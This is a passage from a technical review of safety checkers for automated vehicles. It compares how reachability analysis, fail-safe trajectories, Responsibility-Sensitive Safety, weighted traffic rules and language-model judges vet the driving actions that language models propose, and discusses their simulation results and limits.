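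SanDRA's set for the ego vehicle contains options, and the vehicle needs only one. Enlarging the set can be the cautious choice when it instead contains possible outcomes, which must all be safe. Hafez and colleagues, for example, use recorded movements of a robot to compute everywhere it might end up while following one concrete plan. The whole region must be clear of obstacles, so a larger region makes the check stricter. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, similarly predict every position an automated car might occupy given sensor noise and disturbances.

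### Checking an actual path

To confirm that a safe path exists, a planner produces a candidate path as a specific sequence of states, and software tests it using the car's full outline, realistic steering limits and the complete formula. Checking one path is much easier than reasoning about all paths at once, so the test can use a more accurate model of the car.

Lercher and Althoff emphasize that their reachable set only narrows the search, and that the planner must still ensure that the final path follows the rules. If the planner finds no such path in time, the vehicle can use a fail-safe trajectory that it computed earlier, so an overly optimistic set wastes computing time but does not make the car less safe. In *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff propose verifying every planned trajectory during the drive, allowing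 for uncertain measurements and disturbances to the car's motion.

A planner can prove that a safe path exists by finding one, and an empty reachable set can prove that none exists. If the set is not empty but the planner finds no path, a safe path may still exist, but the car has to act as if there is none.

In SanDRA, a planner can search for a path inside the reachable set, or the controller can carry out the approved action pair directly. In their motorway simulations, Lin and colleagues translated each pair into one of the simulator's five built-in actions. Moving left while accelerating, decelerating or keeping speed all became the same "lane left" action, although the checker had verified them as different manoeuvres. The simulator then chose the exact movement, and nothing confined the vehicle to the computed set. The simulations provide evidence that the method works in practice,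 but the proof doesn't cover the paths the vehicle took.

### The junction in Göppingen

The junction described at the beginning, where the user told the ego vehicle to "drive faster", is in Göppingen, Germany. The table shows how GPT-4o's three proposals fared over the horizon of 25 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

| Proposal | Conditions of the check | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ACCELERATE, RIGHT-LANE | Most-likely prediction | Empty from step 24 |
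| 2. KEEP, RIGHT-LANE | Most-likely prediction | Becomes empty |
| 3. DECELERATE, FOLLOW-LANE | Most-likely prediction | Non-empty, and a planner finds a path |
| 3. DECELERATE, FOLLOW-LANE | Set-based prediction | Non-empty |
| 3. DECELERATE, FOLLOW-LANE | Three traffic rules added | Becomes empty |

The first two rejections are well supported, because an empty set rules out every path in the model. A more cautious prediction would not have changed either result, since it would normally include the other vehicles' expected paths and block at least as much of the road. But the first rejection depended on the length of the horizon. The set was very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, so the proposal to accelerate would have passed with a horizon of 2.3 seconds.

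For the third proposal, a planner found a path by sampling inside the reachable set, which was faster than searching everywhere. Lin and colleagues also call this proposal "provably safe" because the reachable set remained non-empty under set-based prediction. However, the planner searched the set based on the most-likely prediction, and a path in that set may enter a region that the set-based prediction forbids. To complete the proof, the planner would also have to find a path in the reachable set computed with set-based prediction.

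The third proposal failed because the safe-distance and braking rules conflicted. A simplified example shows how this can happen even if the distance is sufficient at first. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 7.7 m/s and the car ahead is stationary, 10 metres away. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 8.0 metres, so it initially complies. The next table shows the situation one second later.

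| Braking | Speed | Remaining gap | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 5.7 m/s | 3.3 m | 5.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 1.7 m/s | 5.3 m | 0.9 m |

No braking rate satisfies both the safe-distance rule and the rule against abrupt braking. Keeping a safe distance requires braking at more than 2 m/s², which Maierhofer and colleagues treat as abrupt.

The vehicle then braked to a standstill using its fallback, which is exempt from the rule on abrupt braking. The same braking would not have been allowed under the third proposal.

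### Working backwards from a collision

SanDRA starts from the present and computes where the ego vehicle can go. DualShield, the game-based method by Yang and colleagues, uses *backward reachability*, which starts from the collision states and computes which earlier states lead to them whatever the ego vehicle does. It gives each combination of relative position and motion a value V, the smallest distance that will separate the vehicles if the ego vehicle makes its best response to the other driver's worst moves. If V is zero or negative, the other driver can force a collision.

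In the simplest case, a stationary obstacle is directly ahead and the car can only brake, so V is the gap minus the stopping distance. With a gap of 20 metres and braking of 6 m/s², V is 20 − 8.3 = 11.7 metres at 10 m/s. At 16 m/s, the stopping distance is 21.3 metres and V is −1.3 metres, so a collision is unavoidable.

The software looks up these precomputed values while driving. They account for the ego vehicle and the other driver reacting to each other, whereas SanDRA's forward computation fixes the others' predicted regions before the ego vehicle moves. The drawback is that the table grows quickly with the number of variables. With 50 grid points per variable, four variables require 6.25 million entries and six require about 15.6 billion, which is a good reason to consider only one other vehicle at a time, as DualShield does. A forward computation covers only the current scene, but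 it can include many road users and a temporal formula.

A *control barrier function* uses a similar safety value to limit the car's commands from moment to moment. It is a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly when the car is far from danger, but more and more slowly as it approaches the boundary, where h may not fall at all. A filter then changes the planner's command as little as possible to satisfy this condition.

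In the obstacle example, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, with α(h) equal to h per second. At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, the car may still accelerate at up to 1.0 m/s². At the same speed, it must brake at 5.0 m/s² or more at 10 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 8.3 metres.

Designing a suitable h for real traffic by hand is difficult, so Yang and colleagues get one from their precomputed V. Their filter corrects each command just before the car executes it, so it can work with any planner. However, it does not check whether a proposal such as "move to the left lane" can succeed within the next few seconds while obeying traffic rules. It may keep correcting commands for a lane change that was impossible from the start, whereas a forward reachable set can rule out that lane change before the car begins it.

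## The fallback manoeuvre, and what checking gains and costs

When the checker rejects every proposal, or the planner finds no path inside the reachable set, the car is still moving and there may not be time to work out a safe response. The software therefore computes a *fail-safe trajectory* in advance. This fallback manoeuvre avoids collisions with other road users, whatever they legally do, and ends in a state where the ego vehicle can stay safe.

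In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff describe a planner that optimizes the car's path for the most probable movements of other vehicles, but always keeps ready an emergency manoeuvre that can stop the car without a collision.

### How much of a plan the car may use

A comfortable plan covers many seconds, and set-based prediction often finds a possible collision in its later part. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, keep the earlier part of such a plan instead of rejecting all of it. Their software finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment at which the car can leave the plan and still avoid a collision. It cuts the plan off at that moment and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to the end. The car may carry out only this combination.

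Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead that its planner has not detected. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the limits in Pek and Althoff's road tests, the car needs 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres to stop. It can follow the faulty plan for another 34.5 metres, or about 3.4 seconds, and must then brake. If the planner detects the obstacle before then, the car never uses the fallback.

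The software tries braking first, because passengers usually prefer it, and evaluates swerving if braking is not enough. Moving 3.5 metres into the next lane at 8 m/s² takes about 1.2 seconds, including the reaction time. At 20 m/s, the car covers 25 metres in that time, but it would need 56 metres to stop. The car can therefore start swerving much later than it could start braking. However, swerving requires a free lane, and the harder the car swerves, the less grip remains for braking.

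### Where the fallback has to end

The fallback has to end in an *invariably safe state*, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. A fallback that avoids collisions for five seconds is of little use if it leaves the car travelling at speed just in front of a wall. The simplest invariably safe state is standing still in a suitable place. For motorways, Lin and colleagues suggest switching to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

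Pek and Althoff test distances because software cannot simulate an unlimited future. A state passes if the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead to brake or swerve in time, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. Every state that passes is safe under the stated assumptions, though some safe states fail. A fail-safe trajectory that ends in a passing state therefore proves that a safe way out exists, which SanDRA's non-empty reachable set does not prove.

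Stopping is not safe everywhere. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University gives the example of stopping on a British motorway in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, which collects comments on related work from the same group. The proof assumes that drivers behind will keep their distance and stop as well.

### From one decision to the next

Each check covers only a few seconds, but Pek and Althoff use induction to extend the guarantee to the whole drive:

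1. The car starts at a standstill, where staying put is a valid fallback.
2. While it carries out a verified plan, the software tries to verify a new one.
3. If the new plan ends with its own valid fallback, the car adopts it.
4. If not, the car continues with the old plan, including the old fallback.

The car has a valid fallback in either case, so the same reasoning applies to every later decision. A failed check does not necessarily cause an emergency stop, because the car may still have part of its old plan left to carry out. Even after the fallback has begun, the car can return to normal driving as soon as the software verifies a new plan.

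The fourth step works only if the old fallback is still safe when the car needs it. With set-based prediction, it stays safe whatever another driver legally does next, because the predicted region already included that movement. If the car predicts only the most likely movement, a single unexpected one can put another car in the way of the fallback.

A driver who breaks one of the assumed rules can also invalidate the fallback partway through a manoeuvre. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* examines this problem, using overtaking as an example. Its method divides a plan into sections where the car could remain safe indefinitely and "passageways" where its safety depends on others following the assumed rules. Shortening these passageways before the car sets off reduces the risk but does not remove it.

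The induction also requires the car to start in a safe state. If the software takes over when the car is already too close to the vehicle ahead, there may be no valid fallback. The car can brake as hard as possible, but this is not guaranteed to prevent a collision. Many of SanDRA's simulated drives began close to this situation.

### Late, malformed and missing answers

SanDRA's fail-safe trajectory takes over if the language model answers late, the connection to it drops, or it hallucinates. Missing and badly formatted answers are easy to detect. A well-formed answer based on a misreading of the scene is harder to recognize, but the checker tests it like any other proposal.

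An immediate emergency manoeuvre would be excessive for a single missed answer. Spieker and colleagues use several layers of fallback, which their software tries in this order:

1. another driving behaviour that passes the check, such as staying in the lane instead of changing it;
2. the rest of the last planned path;
3. the fail-safe trajectory;
4. an emergency stop.

The emergency stop does not have to pass the check. The car uses it when the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory no longer hold, so it must be simple enough to work without information about the surroundings. In simulation, the car kept receiving stable commands even when the planned paths were very likely to be broken. In another test, the researchers deliberately made the lane-change behaviour too optimistic. Without the checks, the car pulled out in front of a faster vehicle and crashed 3.4 seconds later. With the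 checks, it stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed.

### Tests with planners that ignore traffic

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested this kind of safety layer in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The layer accepts paths from any planner, checks them against every legal movement of the other road users, and supplies a fallback when necessary. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead. The car may follow a route only if the software has also found an emergency manoeuvre for it.

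In these simulations the car carried out only safe paths, even with a planner that took no account of other road users.

Pek and Althoff ran a similar test with a real BMW. They wrote a planner that chose random speeds and steered the car from side to side, and they placed a foam car in the car's lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle, until the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped it just in front of the foam car. In other tests, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that had cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian with simulated movements. It avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. The tests show that a real car can follow these fallbacks, but the other road users were dummies or simulations, so the results provide little evidence of how real drivers would respond.

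### How often the fallback steps in

A car can avoid collisions by never moving, so a safety result means little without a measure of how well the car still drives. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, argue that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate.

Matthias Althoff, who led the Munich group, says in the TUM press release that the safety layer did not impair driving performance. Two of the experts who commented for the Science Media Centre disagreed. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go driving, and described an example in which the car moved around a pedestrian who was still on the pavement. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a graph by Pek and colleagues in which the car spent more than half its time on a fail-safe path. He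 warned that a car that keeps slowing down could be a nuisance, and perhaps a danger, to others.

Pek and Althoff found a much lower rate in ordinary traffic. They used recordings from the four BMW drives near Munich described earlier and treated the human driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan to be checked. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered the fallback. The table breaks down these 101 cases, using counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

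| Reason for the fallback | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Planning software failed to find a fallback | 14 | No |
| Car ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

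Better maps and software could prevent most of the unjustified cases. The longest unjustified case lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, also reports that passengers in user studies of a cruise control system seemed to feel safer and more comfortable with the safety layer.

The two rates differ so much partly because they come from different kinds of driving. The low rate comes from recordings of a human driver. A human who sees the traffic rarely needs correcting, and this driver usually had right of way on the route. The software never took control during these recordings, so an intervention could not affect what happened next. The 2020 study used recorded situations chosen for being critical. Neither rate predicts how often a language model would need the fallback.

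### SanDRA against DiLu

Lin and colleagues measured this with a language model, comparing SanDRA with DiLu in highway-env, a closed-loop motorway simulator. Setting 1 had four lanes with moderate traffic, setting 2 had four lanes with denser traffic, and setting 3 had five lanes with the same denser traffic. Each setting had ten starting situations, repeated three times. A run lasted 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, or six seconds of driving.

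SanDRA used GPT-4o, with instructions not to change lanes too often and to obey the three German traffic rules. The researchers tested four versions of the checker, with either type of prediction and with or without the rules in the specification. Each cell in the table gives the results for settings 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The distances are averages over the runs that ended without a collision.

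| Version | Runs without a collision (%) | Distance (m) | Steps using the fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7 | 116.5 / 94.8 / 102.4 | No fallback |
| Most-likely, no rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3 | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3 |
| Most-likely, with rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100 | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1 |
| Set-based, no rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9 |
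| Set-based, with rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8 |

Both versions with set-based prediction avoided every collision, while DiLu crashed in nearly half its runs in setting 2. Thirty short runs per setting are too few to show that the crash rate is low, but the difference in dense traffic is large.

Checking against a most-likely prediction without traffic rules was much less effective. In setting 1, this version crashed more often than DiLu, which had no formal check. Its prediction did not allow for the car ahead braking, so the checker could approve an action that became unsafe when that car braked.

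The size of DiLu's lead in setting 1 is uncertain because its published figures are inconsistent. A success rate of 93.3% means two crashes in 30 runs, but an average of 27.7 collision-free steps out of 30 would require at least three crashes, even if each happened at the very start.

With set-based prediction and no rules, SanDRA drove about 2% less far than DiLu in setting 1 and 16% less far in setting 3. Distances in the denser settings are hard to compare because DiLu's averages leave out the runs in which it crashed, which were probably the hardest. Lin and colleagues note that SanDRA changed lanes more often than DiLu, which suggests that the checker did not simply keep the car in its lane.

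Highway-env has no emergency manoeuvres, so the researchers used its "slower" action with harder braking as the fallback in these simulations. Unlike a fail-safe trajectory, this braking was not verified in advance to avoid a collision, so the induction argument does not cover these runs. The version with most-likely prediction and traffic rules still crashed once. Lin and colleagues explain that the fallback can fail if the car already has no safe action.

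This braking may also have been unrealistically strong. The researchers set the action to reduce the target speed by 15 m/s, with a time constant of 0.6 seconds. Unless the simulator limits it, a standard speed controller would then produce an initial deceleration of 25 m/s² (15/0.6), more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. DiLu had no fallback, so some of SanDRA's advantage may come from its emergency brake rather than from the reachability analysis. Giving DiLu the same brake, triggered by a simple distance threshold, would have helped separate the two effects.

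### The effect on traffic rules

The next table shows the average number of steps, out of a possible 30, in which the car obeyed the rules. The last column counts steps in which the car avoided collisions and obeyed all three rules. Every version kept to the speed limit throughout.

| Version | Safe distance | No abrupt braking without reason | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 15.7 / 12.1 / 13.8 | 24.4 / 14.7 / 19.6 | 12.3 / 8.0 / 9.6 |
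| Most-likely, no rules | 23.3 / 17.5 / 16.9 | 21.7 / 19.5 / 20.6 | 15.3 / 10.9 / 11.1 |
| Most-likely, with rules | 28.5 / 27.2 / 27.5 | 26.8 / 26.3 / 27.2 | 20.0 / 19.9 / 20.3 |
| Set-based, no rules | 25.0 / 21.4 / 19.6 | 16.2 / 14.3 / 13.7 | 16.5 / 14.1 / 13.1 |
| Set-based, with rules | 28.4 / 27.7 / 27.6 | 25.3 / 23.9 / 23.3 | 20.8 / 20.9 / 20.2 |

All the checked versions kept a safe distance more often than DiLu, and did so more often still when the check included the rules. However, set-based prediction without rules broke the braking rule in about half of all steps, compared with 12 to 22% of the steps DiLu completed before crashing or finishing. Lin and colleagues explain that set-based prediction kept larger gaps between vehicles, which often led to unnecessary braking.

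Such braking can endanger people the check does not consider. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex, another of the Science Media Centre's commentators, criticized Pek and colleagues for considering only collisions that involve the automated car. The car's manoeuvres could also make other drivers more likely to hit something else.

Adding the rules improved compliance with the braking rule but did not make it complete, even though the checker should never approve an action that breaks a rule in the specification. The simulator may have braked harder than the checker assumed. It is also unclear from the paper how the researchers counted braking during the fallback.

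With set-based prediction and rules in setting 1, the car broke the distance rule in 1.6 steps and the braking rule in 4.7. At least 23.7 steps should therefore have complied with everything, but the paper reports 20.8 in the last column. That total may exclude some fallback steps.

### Why the rules triggered the fallback so often

Adding the rules raised the fallback rate from 4–8% to about 25%, or roughly seven or eight steps per run. It also reduced the distance the car travelled by 16 to 27%. With set-based prediction in setting 1, the car's average speed fell from 68 to 51 km/h. Once the rules were in place, the type of prediction made almost no difference to the distance, so most of the reduction came from the rules rather than from worst-case assumptions about other drivers.

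Lin and colleagues attribute the high rate to the starting positions. In most runs, the ego vehicle began closer to the car ahead than the safe-distance rule allows. No proposal could pass until the ego vehicle had braked to restore the gap. It then accelerated to make up the lost distance.

This is probably only part of the explanation. With the rules in the check, the car was too close for about two steps per run on average but used the fallback for almost eight steps, so it was already at a safe distance for most of the time it used the fallback. The conflict between the distance and braking rules, seen at the junction in Göppingen, may account for the rest.

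Lin and colleagues name two remedies but tested neither. One is to relax the traffic rules, for example by giving the car a few seconds to restore the gap, as the formula for cut-ins does.

 

The other is trajectory repair, which changes a rule-breaking path just enough to make it comply. Starting the simulations with a legal gap would show how often the rules trigger the fallback in ordinary driving, not just while the car recovers from a bad start.

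### Whether the simulator waited for the model

GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to respond, almost as long as an entire run. The simulation almost certainly paused during each query, though the paper does not state this. If the traffic had kept moving, about 28 decisions would have passed during each query, and late answers would have pushed the fallback rate close to 100%. In the runs without traffic rules, the fallback rate stayed below 8%.

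The results therefore show how well SanDRA drives when the model's answers arrive instantly. A real car could keep following its last verified plan while it waits for an answer, as the induction argument allows. But the set-based checks covered only 1.6 seconds, so with GPT-4o the car would typically finish its verified plan and have to start its fallback about four seconds before the next answer arrived. The faster local Qwen3 model would usually answer in time, although Lin and colleagues did not report closed-loop results for it.

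## Other checkers: probabilistic rules, distance formulas and industry validation layers

SanDRA rejects a proposal that breaks any rule in its specification, which is one reason its simulated car used the fallback in about a quarter of steps. Other checkers are less strict. They may let one rule outweigh another, test only the current gaps between vehicles, or rely on a trained model's output. Many are easier to build or faster to run than a reachability analysis, but few can prove anything about the car's path.

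### Traffic rules with weights

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *Markov logic network* to check the actions a vision-language model proposes. A Markov logic network is a set of logical formulas, each with a weight that determines how strongly it counts.

The network takes in statements that are true or false. Some describe the proposal, such as "the proposed action is to accelerate", and GPT-4o extracts these from the model's sentence. Others describe the road and the car's recent motion. An object detector identifies signs and traffic lights, and GPT-4o classifies the recorded speeds and steering as braking, turning and so on.

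GPT-4o also drafted the traffic rules by converting the California Driver Handbook into formulas. One formula requires the car to stop or slow down if there is a stop sign. Other formulas in the network favour the model's choice. For example, if the model chooses to accelerate, then the car should accelerate. Training on recorded and simulated examples sets the weights.

To compare possible actions, the software adds up the weights of the formulas that each one satisfies. The probability of an action is then

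P = exp(sum of satisfied weights) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model proposes accelerating towards a stop sign. This simplified example has three possible actions and two formulas, with invented weights. The stop-sign rule, shortened to "if there is a stop sign, stop", has a weight of 3, and the formula for following the model's proposal has a weight of 1.

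| Action | Sum of weights | exp(sum) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| Keep speed | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |
| Stop | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |

Stopping is the most probable action and contradicts the proposal. SafeAuto therefore adds the suggestion "The ego vehicle should stop" to its question and asks the model again.

Breaking a rule with a finite weight makes an action less probable but never impossible, and other formulas can outweigh the rule. For example, under one SafeAuto formula, a car that has been accelerating should accelerate or keep its speed. If that formula has a weight of 2.5 and the car has been speeding up, the probability of accelerating rises to 50.6% and that of stopping falls to 30.7%. The proposal to accelerate past the stop sign now passes without any software error. The 50.6% depends on the weights, which reflect the training examples, so it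 is not the probability that accelerating is safe.

Giving a rule infinite weight would make it absolute but would still not prove that the car's path is safe. The formulas contain no distances, so the network cannot check whether the car can stop before the line.

Weighted rules have an advantage when rules conflict. SanDRA had no acceptable proposal at the junction in Göppingen because its distance and braking rules could not both be satisfied. A Markov logic network would still have ranked the available actions.

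Some of SafeAuto's formulas are lenient. The red-light formula for BDD-X, a collection of recorded drives with written explanations, forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding. It does not forbid keeping speed, so a car that drives through the light at a constant 50 km/h satisfies it. The formula for a second collection, DriveLM, only forbids driving "fast" at a red light.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the proposed actions broke traffic rules as they added each part of SafeAuto.

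| Version | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model | 11.64% | 1.03% |
| With better training on numbers | 8.44% | 1.46% |
| With examples of similar past drives as well | 5.90% | 1.03% |
| With the Markov logic network as well | 4.50% | 0.75% |

The network removed about a quarter of the remaining violations in each collection. On DriveLM, which had 685 test conversations, that was only about two cases. On BDD-X, the better training and the past examples together had a larger effect than the network.

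One possible reason violations remain is that the network does not make the final decision. On BDD-X, it only adds a suggestion to the question, and the language model still writes the answer. On DriveLM, where the model picks from a list, the software deletes the options the network classifies as wrong.

The network also depends heavily on the proposal it is supposed to check. When the researchers removed the model's proposed action from the network's inputs, the share of correct actions on BDD-X fell from 92.2% to 49.9%. All these figures come from SafeAuto's developers, several of whom worked at the self-driving company Nuro. They tested the system on recorded scenes, without letting it drive.

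### A distance formula for every moment

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) uses fixed numerical limits instead of weights. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it, so they aim for an automated car that never causes an accident, even if it is sometimes involved in one.

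For a car following another in the same lane, RSS takes in the current gap and the two speeds. The gap must be at least

d_min = v·ρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

or zero if this is negative. As in the formula for the legal safe distance, v and v_L are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leader, and b and b_L are their braking rates. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the highest acceleration the ego vehicle may use during that time. If *a* is zero, the formula is identical to the legal one.

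*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes sample values from a previous study of car-following. The table compares them with the earlier German example when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s.

| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Legal formula: ρ = 0.4 s, b = 6 m/s², b_L = 10 m/s² | 21.3 m |
| RSS with the same values and a = 2 m/s² | 24.2 m |
| RSS with the sample values: ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b = 4, b_L = 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
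| RSS as in the second row, but the leader can stop instantly | 44.2 m |

The sample values require a longer gap mainly because they let the ego vehicle brake comfortably. Allowing for acceleration adds only 2.9 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because both extremes cause problems. If the leader's assumed braking is too weak, a real leader may brake harder and invalidate the proof. If it is infinite, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

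### What the car must do when the gap is too short

RSS also prescribes how the ego vehicle must respond once the gap falls below d_min. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too short.

The proof that the ego vehicle never hits the car ahead uses induction, as Pek and Althoff's does. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the prescribed response to work, so the ego vehicle either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than b_L and does not reverse.

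The check therefore takes very little computation. The formula already includes the leader's hardest braking, so the software doesn't need predicted regions or reachable sets. It can also consider each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on acceleration. This works because the required responses never tell the car to speed up. If a rule also made cars accelerate when someone approached quickly from behind, the car might have to brake for one neighbour and accelerate for another.

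Hasuo describes how RSS can supervise an untrusted planner. The planner drives while the safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over, carries out the prescribed response and then returns control to the planner.

In this arrangement, RSS intervenes when a situation becomes dangerous, much as a control barrier function does. Unlike SanDRA's reachable set, it does not determine in advance whether "move to the left lane" can succeed. RSS also needs a separate condition, response and proof for each type of situation, such as following, cutting in or crossing. Hasuo notes that the number of situations is huge and that the planner drives unchecked in any situation without a rule.

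### Who is to blame

RSS assigns blame for a collision to the road user who failed to respond properly. If two cars are approaching each other in one lane, both must brake, but the one going the wrong way must brake harder. The model rests on five principles:

- do not hit the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

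Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the five principles as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. SanDRA's legal safety concerns violations of traffic rules, so driving can meet one standard and fail the other. Speeding on an empty road breaks a traffic rule but none of the five principles. Conversely, Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page describes a car that must swerve into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears. Avoiding the crash takes priority over the rules on lane lines, provided the swerve causes no other collision. If SanDRA's specification included a rule on lane lines, its checker would reject a proposal to make that swerve.

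They also differ on what a car should do after another cuts in. The rule by Maierhofer and colleagues gives the car time to restore the gap with mild braking. RSS requires braking at *b* as soon as the response time ends, and both values of *b* in the table are well above the 2 m/s² that counts as abrupt.

Both approaches leave out some of what other drivers might do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) compares RSS with Althoff and colleagues' set-based predictions, which exclude movements that would make the other driver solely responsible for an accident.

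A blame rule is reliable only if its parameter values are realistic. Under RSS, the ego vehicle would not be to blame for hitting a leader that braked harder than the assumed limit b_L, but a court could still decide that this limit was unrealistically low.

Researchers outside Mobileye have examined the mathematics. Hasuo noted in 2022 that the existing proofs were written by hand, which leaves room for mistakes in complicated situations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then proved the lengthwise part with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and converted the model into Python code for tests in simulation. This is stronger outside evidence than most checkers have, but it covers only the formulas, not the sensors or software of any particular car.

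### A language model as judge

RSS and SanDRA need someone to write each rule as a formula. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, skip that step by having a language model read the law. Their system, DriveReg, uses a vision-language model to describe the camera images and write a search query. Software then finds paragraphs with a similar meaning to the query in traffic laws, driving manuals, court cases and lists of driving norms for the city, and picks out the most relevant sentences.

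GPT-4o receives these sentences and gives two verdicts on each possible action, such as turning left while slowing down. An action is "compliant" if it breaks no binding rule and "safe" if it also follows the non-binding guidelines. The "safe" verdict does not involve calculating whether the car will hit something. DriveReg keeps only the actions that pass both tests and names the rules behind each verdict.

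The researchers wrote 360 scenarios set in Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. Sixty of these were hard cases that involved local rules or several rules at once. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the correct labels.

| Verdict | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, normal cases | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Compliance, hard cases | 86% | 95% | 99% |
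| Safety, normal cases | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Safety, hard cases | 88% | 90% | 94% |

Most of the improvement in compliance on hard cases came from giving GPT-4o the text of the law. Using this text also makes DriveReg easy to move between countries. In one example, it correctly rejected a right turn at a red light in Singapore, although many places in the United States allow that turn.

In 140 real scenes, compliance accuracy was lower, between 91% and 95% depending on the city. Some mistakes came from misreading the images, such as taking a solid lane marking for a broken one. The scores also count rejecting a lawful action and approving an illegal one as equal mistakes, although the second is much worse for a checker.

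Each decision took about 2 seconds, or 1 second without the written reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles, but a human controlled the car. They have published their code, so others can repeat the tests on the written scenarios.

### Imagining the next second

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test a language model's decisions in simulation. The language model chooses one of seven actions, such as "speed up" or "lane changing left". Most actions have a few versions of different strength, and the world model predicts roughly the next second for each.

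The software gives each prediction a cost and carries out the cheapest version. The cost depends mainly on d, the smallest predicted distance in metres to any other road user:

- if d is below 8, the cost is (8 − d)²;
- if d is below 3, the software adds 100;
- it adds a further amount if the car drifts too far sideways.

A version that comes within 5 metres of another car therefore gets a penalty of 9, and one that comes within 2 metres gets a penalty of 136. These thresholds do not change with speed, so a gap of 8 metres at 72 km/h gets no penalty, although the German example required more than 21 metres.

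The method compares predictions instead of proving that an action is safe. Its fixed emergency rules brake when a collision is imminent and can override the choice if every version of the action looks dangerous. But if the world model fails to return a prediction, the software normally carries out the medium-strength version, whereas SanDRA uses its fallback when a result is missing.

Sun and colleagues tested the system in 1,000 drives in the CARLA simulator. Adding the world model raised the share of drives that reached their destination from 30.2% to 51.1% and lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.20%. If the collision rate counts drives, collisions fell from four to two, which could easily be chance. The gain in arrivals is much more convincing, though almost half the drives still failed to arrive. The world model was trained on drives in CARLA, so its predictions may be less accurate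 in real traffic.

### Judging a path from the camera image

Checkers that rely on a list of detected objects cannot react to an object missing from the list. The monitor by Marques and colleagues, described earlier as an example of conformal prediction, works directly from the front camera image. Software draws the planned path on the image, and a vision-language model assesses whether the path is safe to follow.

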